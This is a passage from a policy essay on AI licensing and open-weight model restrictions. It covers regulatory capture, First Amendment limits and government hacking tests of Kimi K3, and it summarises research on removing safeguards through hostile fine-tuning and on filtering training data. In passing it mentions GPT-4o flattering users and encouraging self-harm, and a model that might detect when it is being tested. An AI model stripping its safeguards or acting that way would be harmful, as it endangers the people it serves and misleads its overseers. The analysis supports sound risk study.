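Companies could also capture the regulator. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. An underfunded agency would have to borrow their tests, hire their former staff and accept much of their view of what is reasonable, so its rules would suit the companies that were already large. Those companies could also spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a newcomer could. The industry's early support for licensing adds to the suspicion. OpenAI backed it in 2023, and Anderljung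 and colleagues' paper had contributors employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The same paper warned about capture and suggested independent experts, a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated, and financial help for smaller developers. Training a frontier model also already costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a licence alone would keep out few newcomers. And by 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both promoting rules much weaker than a strong licence, which is odd if they expect a strong licence to protect them from competition. The objection that the agency would depend on companies for expertise is harder to answer, and CAISI's budget makes that dependence worse.

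### What delay costs

Suppose a review delays Heron by 60 days. If all the company's income, which averages $2.7 billion a year, depended on the model, it would lose about $440 million. To justify that loss, the review would have to lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 44 percentage points, or the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.44 points. The first reduction seems very unlikely for most models, but the second is conceivable. So the fifth premise depends heavily on how bad the worst outcomes could be, and people who disagree about that will disagree about licensing even if they accept the same test results.

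Revenue is a crude measure of the cost. Some sales would be delayed rather than lost, and many customers would value the model at more than they paid. The sum also leaves out deaths, which are the main reason for the proposal.

Delay can also reduce safety. A model that finds security flaws helps the people who repair them, and Anderljung and colleagues thought it possible that defenders would gain more than attackers. A 60-day ban on all access would delay those repairs. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by letting selected defenders use the model during the review, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but somebody would have to choose the defenders fairly.

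Writing the rules may take longer than any single review. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider approval a sound policy but warn that American administrative procedure may be too burdensome for such a fast-moving technology. An agency usually has to propose a rule, take comments and defend the result in court. If a regulator had started in April to write a standard based on the network that Mythos Preview had just beaten, it would probably have been useless by December for telling the strongest models apart. Companies also update their models too often for any agency to approve every change.

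A law could set deadlines, let the agency change its tests without a full rulemaking, and require fresh approval only for large changes. But each fix has a drawback. An agency that can't meet a deadline must either approve a model it has not examined or break the law. An agency that can change its tests quickly could use that power to hurt a particular company. A company could split a large change into several small ones to avoid needing fresh approval. These are ordinary problems of regulation, and although they make a bad licensing scheme more likely, a good one is still possible.

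### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes instead that the rules apply to large AI developers, identified for example by their annual spending on AI research. Regulators would look mainly at how each company operates. American law already regulates banks and insurers similarly, because their products change too quickly for regulators to write rules about each one.

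They argue that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming because it spent longer working on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at the same tasks, yet it was almost certainly below the size at which California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied. A regulator that watches for large models could miss small but dangerous ones, which it would at least know about if it watched the company that makes them.

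They also argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A company may lose valuable research secrets, or an employee may sabotage a safety system. OpenAI's July incident is better evidence for this than anything they could cite in 2025. It involved several models, including one that was never meant for customers, and it resulted from how the company ran its research systems. A duty to keep those systems secure would have covered all of it.

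This is a strong objection to licensing each release, but it does not defeat the case for prior approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach could impose strict or lenient duties, and Anderljung and colleagues had already noted that a government could license the developer instead of the activity. European banks need this kind of licence, and supervisors can revoke it. An AI company with a similar licence would not have to wait for approval before each release, so reviews would cause much less delay.

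Licensing companies leaves two gaps. First, an official who approved a company last year has not assessed the model it finished last week, and a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Second, a small company that copied or improved on a frontier model might spend too little to need a licence. The first gap is a reason to combine company licences with a power to halt particular models. FRONTIER includes part of this combination, with its tiers of developers and emergency orders, but it would not require any developer to get permission to operate.

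### Prior approval and the First Amendment

American courts may treat software as speech, which makes prior approval legally riskier than punishment afterwards. A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that a classic prior restraint, such as an order against printing a newspaper article, is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public.

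The leading dispute about software dates from the 1990s, when US arms-export rules required Bernstein to get a licence to publish or teach Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, reasoning that it instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. The case ended without a binding precedent, so the question remains open.

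Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Weights do look more like object code than like an essay, since nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers. A researcher might answer that other researchers study weights and that the field shares its results by publishing them, which is close to Bernstein's argument. A court would probably take this argument more seriously from a university publishing weights than from a company selling access to a hosted model. It would also closely scrutinize any licence that depended on the opinions in a model's answers, because the Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write.

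Even if weights are speech, a licensing law could survive in court. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if it comes with proper procedures. The usual guide is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, which required a decision within a short, fixed time and a prompt ruling by a judge. A licence with no deadline would be vulnerable under that standard, but one with a 60-day limit, a standard confined to dangerous abilities and a fast appeal would have a much better chance. These are largely the same procedures that would protect a company from political abuse.

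Mark and Scher may be a little too confident, since no court has ruled on weights and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. But they expect more trouble from administrative law than from the Constitution. Courts now require clear authority from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic importance, so an agency that based a licensing system on old statutes would probably lose in court. A new law would remove that problem, though the agency would still be slow to write its rules.

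### Drugs, reactors and pathogens

Supporters of AI licensing often point to drug approval. A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and then on people, the Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. Mark and Scher like that this keeps the regulator involved at every stage, which might reduce surprises after approval.

But a drug has a stated use and dose, and the patients in a trial resemble those who will take it later, whereas a model has many uses and its users keep finding more. The worst harm from a drug usually falls on the patient, so a trial can measure how often it happens. The worst harm from a model would probably fall on strangers after somebody misused it, and a trial can't measure how often that would happen. Unlike a drug, a model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. And a drug's maker usually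 has years of patent protection in which to recover the cost of a long review, while a frontier model may be out of date within months.

Nuclear licensing fits better in one respect. Reactor builders have traditionally needed one permit to construct and another licence to operate, so officials examine the safety features before anything dangerous is on the site. An AI regulator could similarly check a company's containment before a large training run and the finished model before its release. The first check is the one OpenAI's research models needed.

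The comparison with a nuclear reactor fails in three ways. First, engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave if it loses its coolant, because the physics is well known. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model, and Anderljung and colleagues called reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved problem. Second, a reactor stays where it was built, so an inspector can visit it and an operator can shut it down, while a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Third, a review of several years is tolerable for a reactor that may run for decades, but it would take longer than most models stay in use.

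For research inside a company, the US Federal Select Agent Program may be a closer match than either. It applies to laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, whether or not they sell anything. Most people who possess these agents must register with the government, follow handling rules, assess security risks and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues cite it as an example of approval at the development stage. A similar scheme would have covered OpenAI's unreleased model from the start. But the program works from a list of known agents, and a laboratory generally knows which ones it has, whereas an AI company learns what its model can do only after training it, sometimes long after.

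## What changes when weights are published

Nobody can recall published weights, so wrongly deciding to publish them is more serious than wrongly deciding to sell access to a model. Someone could therefore reject licences for hosted models but still want to restrict open ones.

### The powers a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI switched back to an earlier version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which later had more than 3 million downloads a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two releases. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have removed the old one.

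| Power | Hosted model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can scan requests for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
| Refusal | The model's training and separate filters both block dangerous requests | Users can leave out the filters and undo the training |
| Repair | One update fixes the model for everyone | Each user chooses whether to install the update |
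| Banning users | The developer can close an account | Users need no account |
| Shutdown | The developer can end all access | Existing copies keep working |

Other companies keep some of these powers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a website can stop offering a model for download and that a cloud company running it for customers knows which model they are using. Neither can do anything about a copy on a private machine, and people can pass copies directly to one another. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the restriction was hard to enforce.

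A developer can also forbid certain uses in writing, but most don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found an acceptable-use policy for only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Most of the 500 came with standard open-source licences, which allow any use. Even a strict policy may be hard to enforce, because developers usually can't see violations and a court might decide that copyright does not cover weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

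### The argument for restriction

The case for keeping a model's weights private has four premises: the model has a dangerous ability, its safeguards will not last once others have the weights, publishing the weights adds to the existing risk, and no other defence will be ready in time.

All four conditions must hold for the same model and the same threat. If safeguards survived publication, an open model would not be much more dangerous than a hosted one. If attackers could already do the same damage with other tools, keeping the weights private would not protect anyone. A model might therefore be too dangerous to publish because of its hacking capabilities, even if it adds nothing to the risk of a biological attack.

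### Government tests of Chinese models

American and British officials have begun testing how well the leading Chinese open-weight models can hack. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

In one test, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

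Another test used 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the strongest American models did it for an average of 20 flaws.

Kimi K3 had a real but limited ability to attack. The simulated network was built with a way in and had no defenders, so one completed attack is weak evidence that the model could breach a well-run company's network. But the testers had to disable the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

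These scores are best read as a minimum. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their tests and reported no attempt to improve Kimi K3's hacking through further training, which an attacker with the weights could try. The scores also don't show how well the next open model will do. Kimi K3 came out only a month after GLM-5.2, so an improvement of six steps can arrive quickly.

CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison, but seemed to resist jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run the model themselves can get around even safeguards that do well in such tests.

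### How long safeguards last

Researchers have tried for years to build safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. They usually measure success by how many training steps a safeguard survives, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. Inventors of new safeguards often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

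Even the larger numbers are not very reassuring, because a few thousand steps may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already made thousands of versions of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. Most attackers would need no skill to get one, since a capable team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can also accidentally weaken its refusals.

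Teams test their defences in different ways, so their claims are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test, with nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with special defences.

A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of those documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

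The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for knowledge useful in an attack. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. They still resisted relearning the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of biology text that had been removed, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training had lasted.

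Attackers can also get around the filter by supplying the missing information themselves. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it could use the information as well as an unfiltered model could. An additional safeguard helped, but no defence in the study withstood an attack that both supplied a passage and retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues observe that somebody who can find the right document may not need a model to read it. That is fair for a simple fact but less convincing for a long project, in which a strong model could find hundreds of documents, combine them and correct the user's mistakes.

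The study is good evidence that filtering can work on small models. Its models had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. A larger model might learn a forbidden subject from the little material that a filter misses, or work it out from permitted science. It would probably also be better at using documents an attacker supplied. Nobody can settle these questions without training much larger filtered models, which would cost far more.

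Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove papers about particular viruses and still have a useful model. Hacking depends on the same understanding of software that makes a model good at programming, so a filter strict enough to prevent hacking might ruin the product. Casper and colleagues regard this as an open question. Researchers have also tried to confine a dangerous skill to one part of a model, so that the developer can remove that part before publication. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at small scale.

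There is strong evidence that today's safeguards do not last, but weaker evidence about what future ones could do, especially for biology. This research does not support a permanent ban on open weights on the grounds that nobody can protect them. It would be much more reckless, though, to pass a law that assumes current safeguards will hold.

### Marginal risk in numbers

Even a dangerous model with no safeguards may add little risk if attackers have other ways to do the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from open models, compared with closed models, older technology or another suitable baseline. To measure it, an analyst has to name the threat and likely attackers, describe existing risks and defences, show what risk the open model adds, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state any assumptions.

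The Kimi K3 results give a rough example. Suppose 1,000 attackers each attack a small, weakly defended network once, like the one in the government test. Before Kimi K3's release, their best option is a leading hosted model, which completes the attack about six times in ten if its safeguards are off. If the safeguards fail for one attacker in 20, then 50 attackers get the model's help and about 30 of them succeed.

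After the release, the attackers can use Kimi K3. It completes the attack one time in ten, so 100 of them succeed. The release has added 70 break-ins, which is its marginal risk in this example.

Now suppose the hosted model's safeguards fail for one attacker in five. It helps 200 attackers, and 120 succeed. More attackers succeed with the hosted model than with Kimi K3, so the release adds little or nothing to the risk. The two models are equally useful to attackers when the safeguards fail for about one attacker in six. An open model's marginal risk therefore depends partly on how well other companies protect their hosted models, and it rises as that protection improves.

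The real numbers are much less certain. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from less than 1% to about 45%. Real attackers would also try more than once. A company that hosts a model may notice repeated attempts and close the account, while someone with the weights can keep trying for as long as they can pay for computing power. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, twenty independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. The example therefore probably understates how much the release helps an attacker who keeps trying.

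Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. In their own assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

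The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, when the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to find such flaws automatically. It also relied on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. The method is still useful, but models have improved so much that somebody needs to repeat the assessment. The method also leaves out the benefits of openness and any danger that nobody has thought of, so it isn't enough on its own for deciding whether a company should publish.

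### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who can spend at least $1 million on computing power but cannot build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and to make it as good as possible at either biology or hacking.

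The altered model almost never refused requests and was no less capable than before. The biology training also helped. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a stronger hosted model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it matched o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

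The hacking training achieved little. Like o3, the altered model failed all five simulated network attacks unless the testers gave it hints. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could raise the model to the High level and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, and OpenAI published the weights.

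OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its comparison probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because it gave gpt-oss extra training and did not do the same for its rivals' open models. It may still have underestimated the model's absolute danger. The training sets were fairly small, so an attacker with better data might have done more, and most of the tests used harmless substitutes for real attack work.

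The experiment also gives a reason for caution about filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several sets of biology data, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that halving. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which the filter removed far more of the relevant text. It does suggest that a developer's claim to have filtered its data means little without details of the filtering.

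Other developers can copy the method, but the reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss. That model failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks, and newer models are much better at those, so a developer that wants to publish a stronger model would have to repeat the whole process. Few seem to do so. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

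Wallace and colleagues also warned against looking only at marginal risk. A series of releases could each add a little and together make a very dangerous ability available to everyone. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack. If each new open model improved by the same amount, the third release after Kimi K3 would finish all 32 steps on average. A regulator that compared each model only with the previous one might approve all three. It would also need a fixed limit beyond which no developer could publish, however small the latest improvement.

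### What people have done with open models

The best-documented harm from open weights involves image models. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found versions of open text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

The record of image models with published weights shows that some people will remove safeguards, share the results and cause serious harm. It is weaker evidence about frontier language models, because one person with a laptop can cause harm with an image model, whereas an attack on a power grid would require a much larger model and probably several people with other skills.

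Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about the models available then, but it is weak evidence about Kimi K3, which appeared a year later, and weaker still about later models.

The lack of recorded cases is also partly due to how people find them. A company that hosts a model can search its own logs for criminals, but a victim or researcher who finds suspicious code may have no way to tell which open model produced it. The records of 2026 are therefore likely to contain more incidents with hosted models even if open ones did just as much harm. For example, OpenAI reconstructed the Hugging Face break-in after its own monitoring raised an alarm, but it would have had nothing to investigate if a stranger had run the same agents from downloaded weights.

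### Time to build other defences

The case for restriction also requires that other protections will come too late, which varies a good deal by threat.

Software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it, so they benefit from having a powerful model before attackers do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months to find and repair flaws with a hosted model before anyone can download one that hacks as well. The institute warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

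Withholding a model's weights for a few months may give a large software company that updates its products automatically enough time to fix them, but it is not enough for a water company with 20-year-old control systems that it can't easily replace. Withholding them for a year would help the water company only if it used that time to fix its systems and nobody else published a similar model before it finished.

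Defences against biological attacks can work whichever model the attacker uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. If every supplier did this reliably, an open model's knowledge of biology would be less dangerous, though not harmless. Until they do, the case for restricting open weights is stronger in biology than the thin evidence of past misuse might suggest, because a successful attack could kill a great many people.

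It is largely too late to prevent fake sexual images by restricting open weights, because a ban on new open-weight models would not remove the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues noted that suitable models already run on ordinary phones and laptops, and thought it more practical to act against the sharing of the images and of models made specially to produce them.

### The November framework

In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues try to turn these considerations into a procedure for developers. A developer judges a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make by modifying it, then considers who might use it, where, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because nobody can monitor or withdraw an open model, an ability that would be tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to publish.

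The result places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the model with open weights, provided that even altered versions pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or opens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Under the framework, developers should also check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

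Z.AI's role in writing this framework matters because the company is known for publishing weights, yet it has accepted in principle that some models should stay private. Z.AI also says it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the full weights. But the framework is voluntary, and it sets no numerical limit, leaving the overall judgement to the developer. Two companies could follow it honestly and still put the same model in different zones, and if the more optimistic one published the weights, it would decide the outcome for everyone.

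Heron would be a hard case because of its result in the power station test. Before publishing it, the developer would have to fine-tune it for attacks, measure how much more it could then do than existing open models, and ask whether power companies could cope. If the answers were uncertain, the yellow zone would let the developer keep Heron hosted while it found out more. If the developer published Heron and learned of the danger later, the framework could rely only on websites to remove the files, cloud companies to look for misuse, and power companies to hurry to repair their systems.

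## The argument against restricting open weights

Someone can accept that some models are too dangerous to publish and still oppose a law against publishing them. The law might fail at its purpose by only moving the publishing abroad. It might also do harm by concentrating power in a few companies and governments, taking a tool away from researchers and defenders, or making countries and firms rely on models that somebody else can switch off.

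### The letter of July 2026

All four arguments appear in some form in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) described the signers as a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with organising it. The letter began with 25 companies, including Palantir, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signers, not including Anthropic.

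Many of the signers make money from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out such chips. Companies that build products on other people's models want those models to be cheap. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the model developers in the first group, such as Meta and Mistral, all publish weights already. OpenAI and Google sell mostly hosted models, so their support is a little more surprising, although signing committed them to nothing. Anthropic sells closed models, so its absence also fits its business. The arguments may still be right, but the 270 signatures are poor evidence for them.

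The signers concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" but do not explain when a restriction would stop being premature or name any ability that a developer should keep private.

### How far behind the open models are

The substitution argument assumes that foreign developers will publish models about as good as the ones a law keeps private, that attackers can get them, and that the law cannot reach those developers. If all three are true, the law burdens domestic developers considerably and protects hardly anyone. Attackers can get the models, because anyone can download published weights. Whether the foreign models will be good enough depends on how far open models trail hosted ones.

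Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between open and hosted models by taking an open model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first day a publicly available hosted model matched it. On 3 December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a hosted model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is shortest when the weights are released (64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November) and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, so the lag behind the best model in any laboratory is probably longer.

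Other estimates of general ability are close to this. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average lag of open models at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the May gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla signed the July letter, but its estimate of the lag is no shorter than Epoch AI's.

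The gap looks wider on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Faults at the companies that host open models for testers may explain part of that difference. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI's own measure showed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in the spring.

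Open models trail further on hacking than on general ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that figure for GLM-5.3. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new Kimi model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months. Reasonable working estimates are therefore three months for general ability and five to seven for hacking, though both are quite uncertain.

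### What a national rule would buy

Suppose a hosted model reaches some ability. Let L be the number of months until a foreign open model matches it, and D the number until a domestic developer would publish a match if the law allowed it. Without a ban, everyone can download a model with that ability after L or D months, whichever is shorter. A domestic ban makes them wait L months, so it delays access by L − D months if D is smaller and doesn't delay it otherwise.

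On Raschka's December figures, L is about three months and D about six, so an American ban would not delay attackers. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had already been available for almost four weeks. Blocking Ergo's release would not have kept any capability from attackers, unless Ergo was better at some particular dangerous task, which a general score might not show.

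The table shows how long it would be before anyone could download a model as capable as today's best hosted one, if only American and Chinese developers mattered.

| | Chinese developers publish | Chinese developers stop publishing |
|---|---|---|
| American developers may publish | About 3 months | About 6 months |
| American developers may not publish | About 3 months | No fixed limit; it lasts until somebody leaks or steals a model |

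A ban would gain more time if an American company wanted to publish a frontier model. Suppose the company behind Heron planned to release the weights on 1 April 2027. D would then be zero, so a ban would gain the whole of L. An open model with Heron's general ability would not appear until about July, and one that matched its hacking ability would not appear until some time between September and November. So the substitution argument is strong against a ban on publishing models like Ergo but much weaker against a ban on publishing Heron.

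### Whether the extra months are worth having

The best evidence that closed models are safer comes from Anthropic, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open model with similar abilities arrived about five months later. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in that conclusion. Their figure also counts vulnerabilities found, not repairs written and installed.

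That last step is a serious weakness. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users install it, so a few extra months are worth little to organisations that are slow to install fixes.

The lag could also change, because Chinese developers depend partly on American technology. They need advanced chips, which the US government restricts, and some may use distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but it did far worse than American models at exploiting browser flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason. Presumably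 distillation passes on common skills more easily than rare ones, though nobody outside Moonshot knows how much Kimi K3 relied on it.

If American companies guarded their models' outputs better, L might grow. A ban on publishing Heron would then gain one more month for each month added to L, but a ban on publishing Ergo would still gain no time until L passed six months. The July signers defend distillation as a normal technique and oppose broad limits on it. This is awkward for them because their case against a national ban is strongest if foreign models keep up, and distillation may be one reason they do.

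The other possibility is an agreement with China, which would move the world to the bottom right of the table. One large advantage of such an agreement is that each side could easily see whether the other was complying, because a model that anyone can download is hard to hide, whereas a government can hide a training run. Z.AI's part in the November framework also suggests that at least one Chinese developer might accept limits.

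But there is no sign of such an agreement yet, and it may be hard to get. In the table, restraint by China alone adds three months to the wait and restraint by America alone adds none, so American negotiators would probably have to offer something besides their own restraint. A government could also let a model leak and claim it was stolen. Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, would have to join unless they were too far behind to matter.

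### Whether small developers will catch up anyway

A ban would become harder to enforce if many more developers could build strong models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this is likely. They start from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is training compute in FLOP. More compute lowers the loss, but by less and less, and no amount brings it below 1.7.

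They then imagine two developers who both start with $1,000. One spends the same amount on every new model, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from better chips, which provide 1.4 times as much computing for the money each year, and from better methods, which make that computing 2.8 times as effective each year. The bigger spender pulls ahead at first, but as it nears the floor it has little left to gain, while the smaller developer is still improving quickly.

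With these numbers, the big spender's lead in loss peaks after a little over three years. After ten years, its budget would be more than 300,000 times the other's, but its lead would be less than half its peak. An older version of the scaling formula puts the peak at about ten years, so the timing depends heavily on the assumptions.

Gundlach and colleagues' model matters for substitution because a ban works only if the few developers able to match the frontier obey it, and the model implies that their number will grow. It does not address whether they would publish their weights, and a small developer could keep its system private. The model also describes systems that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether it holds for systems that learn from reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, methods that are now a large part of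 how companies build their best systems.

Their data are also thin. Models that were cheap to run did catch up with the best ones on a common benchmark. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed steady or growing. They also accept that a small difference in loss may matter a great deal when models compete, as an attacker's and a defender's would. Recent measurements do not show a steady convergence either. The average lag measured by Epoch rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI measured a hacking gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 that later shrank to four to seven. The measured lag is a better guide than the formula for a decision in 2027.

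### Power in a few hands

Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. If none of them is allowed to release its weights, everyone else has to rent access, and those few companies decide the price, the terms and which questions the models will answer. The July signers add that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure, because a fault or break-in at one company affects all its customers at once.

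Restricting open weights would also give governments more power, which should worry even people who trust the companies. Officials can pressure three or four companies, as they did in June, but they cannot pressure thousands of people running their own copies.

Some evidence suggests that open models restrain prices. Mozilla found on 1 September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a common index and cost 60% as much. AISI's long hacking test cost about $85 a run with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Lower prices also reduce attackers' costs.

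However, publishing weights spreads power less than its supporters suggest, because somebody still has to run the models. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone take up about 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most organisations would rent those chips from a cloud company, quite possibly Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Users would have a real choice of model and host, which has some value, but the market for chips and data centres would remain as concentrated as before. The signers' complaint about technology "in the hands of a few providers" is in tension with Nvidia's position in that market.

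A narrow restriction would also do less harm than a broad one. If a law covered only models with a proven dangerous ability, companies could still publish slightly weaker ones, which would limit what anyone could charge for a hosted model. If Gundlach and colleagues' model is right, the lead of the richest companies would also eventually shrink by itself, which is another reason to worry less about a restriction. Their paper therefore supports the first argument against restriction but weakens this one.

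The concentration argument is therefore most convincing against a permanent ban, or a ban with a threshold low enough to cover nearly every useful model within a year or two. Because models keep improving, a threshold that covers few models in 2027 could later cover many unless officials raised it as defences improved.

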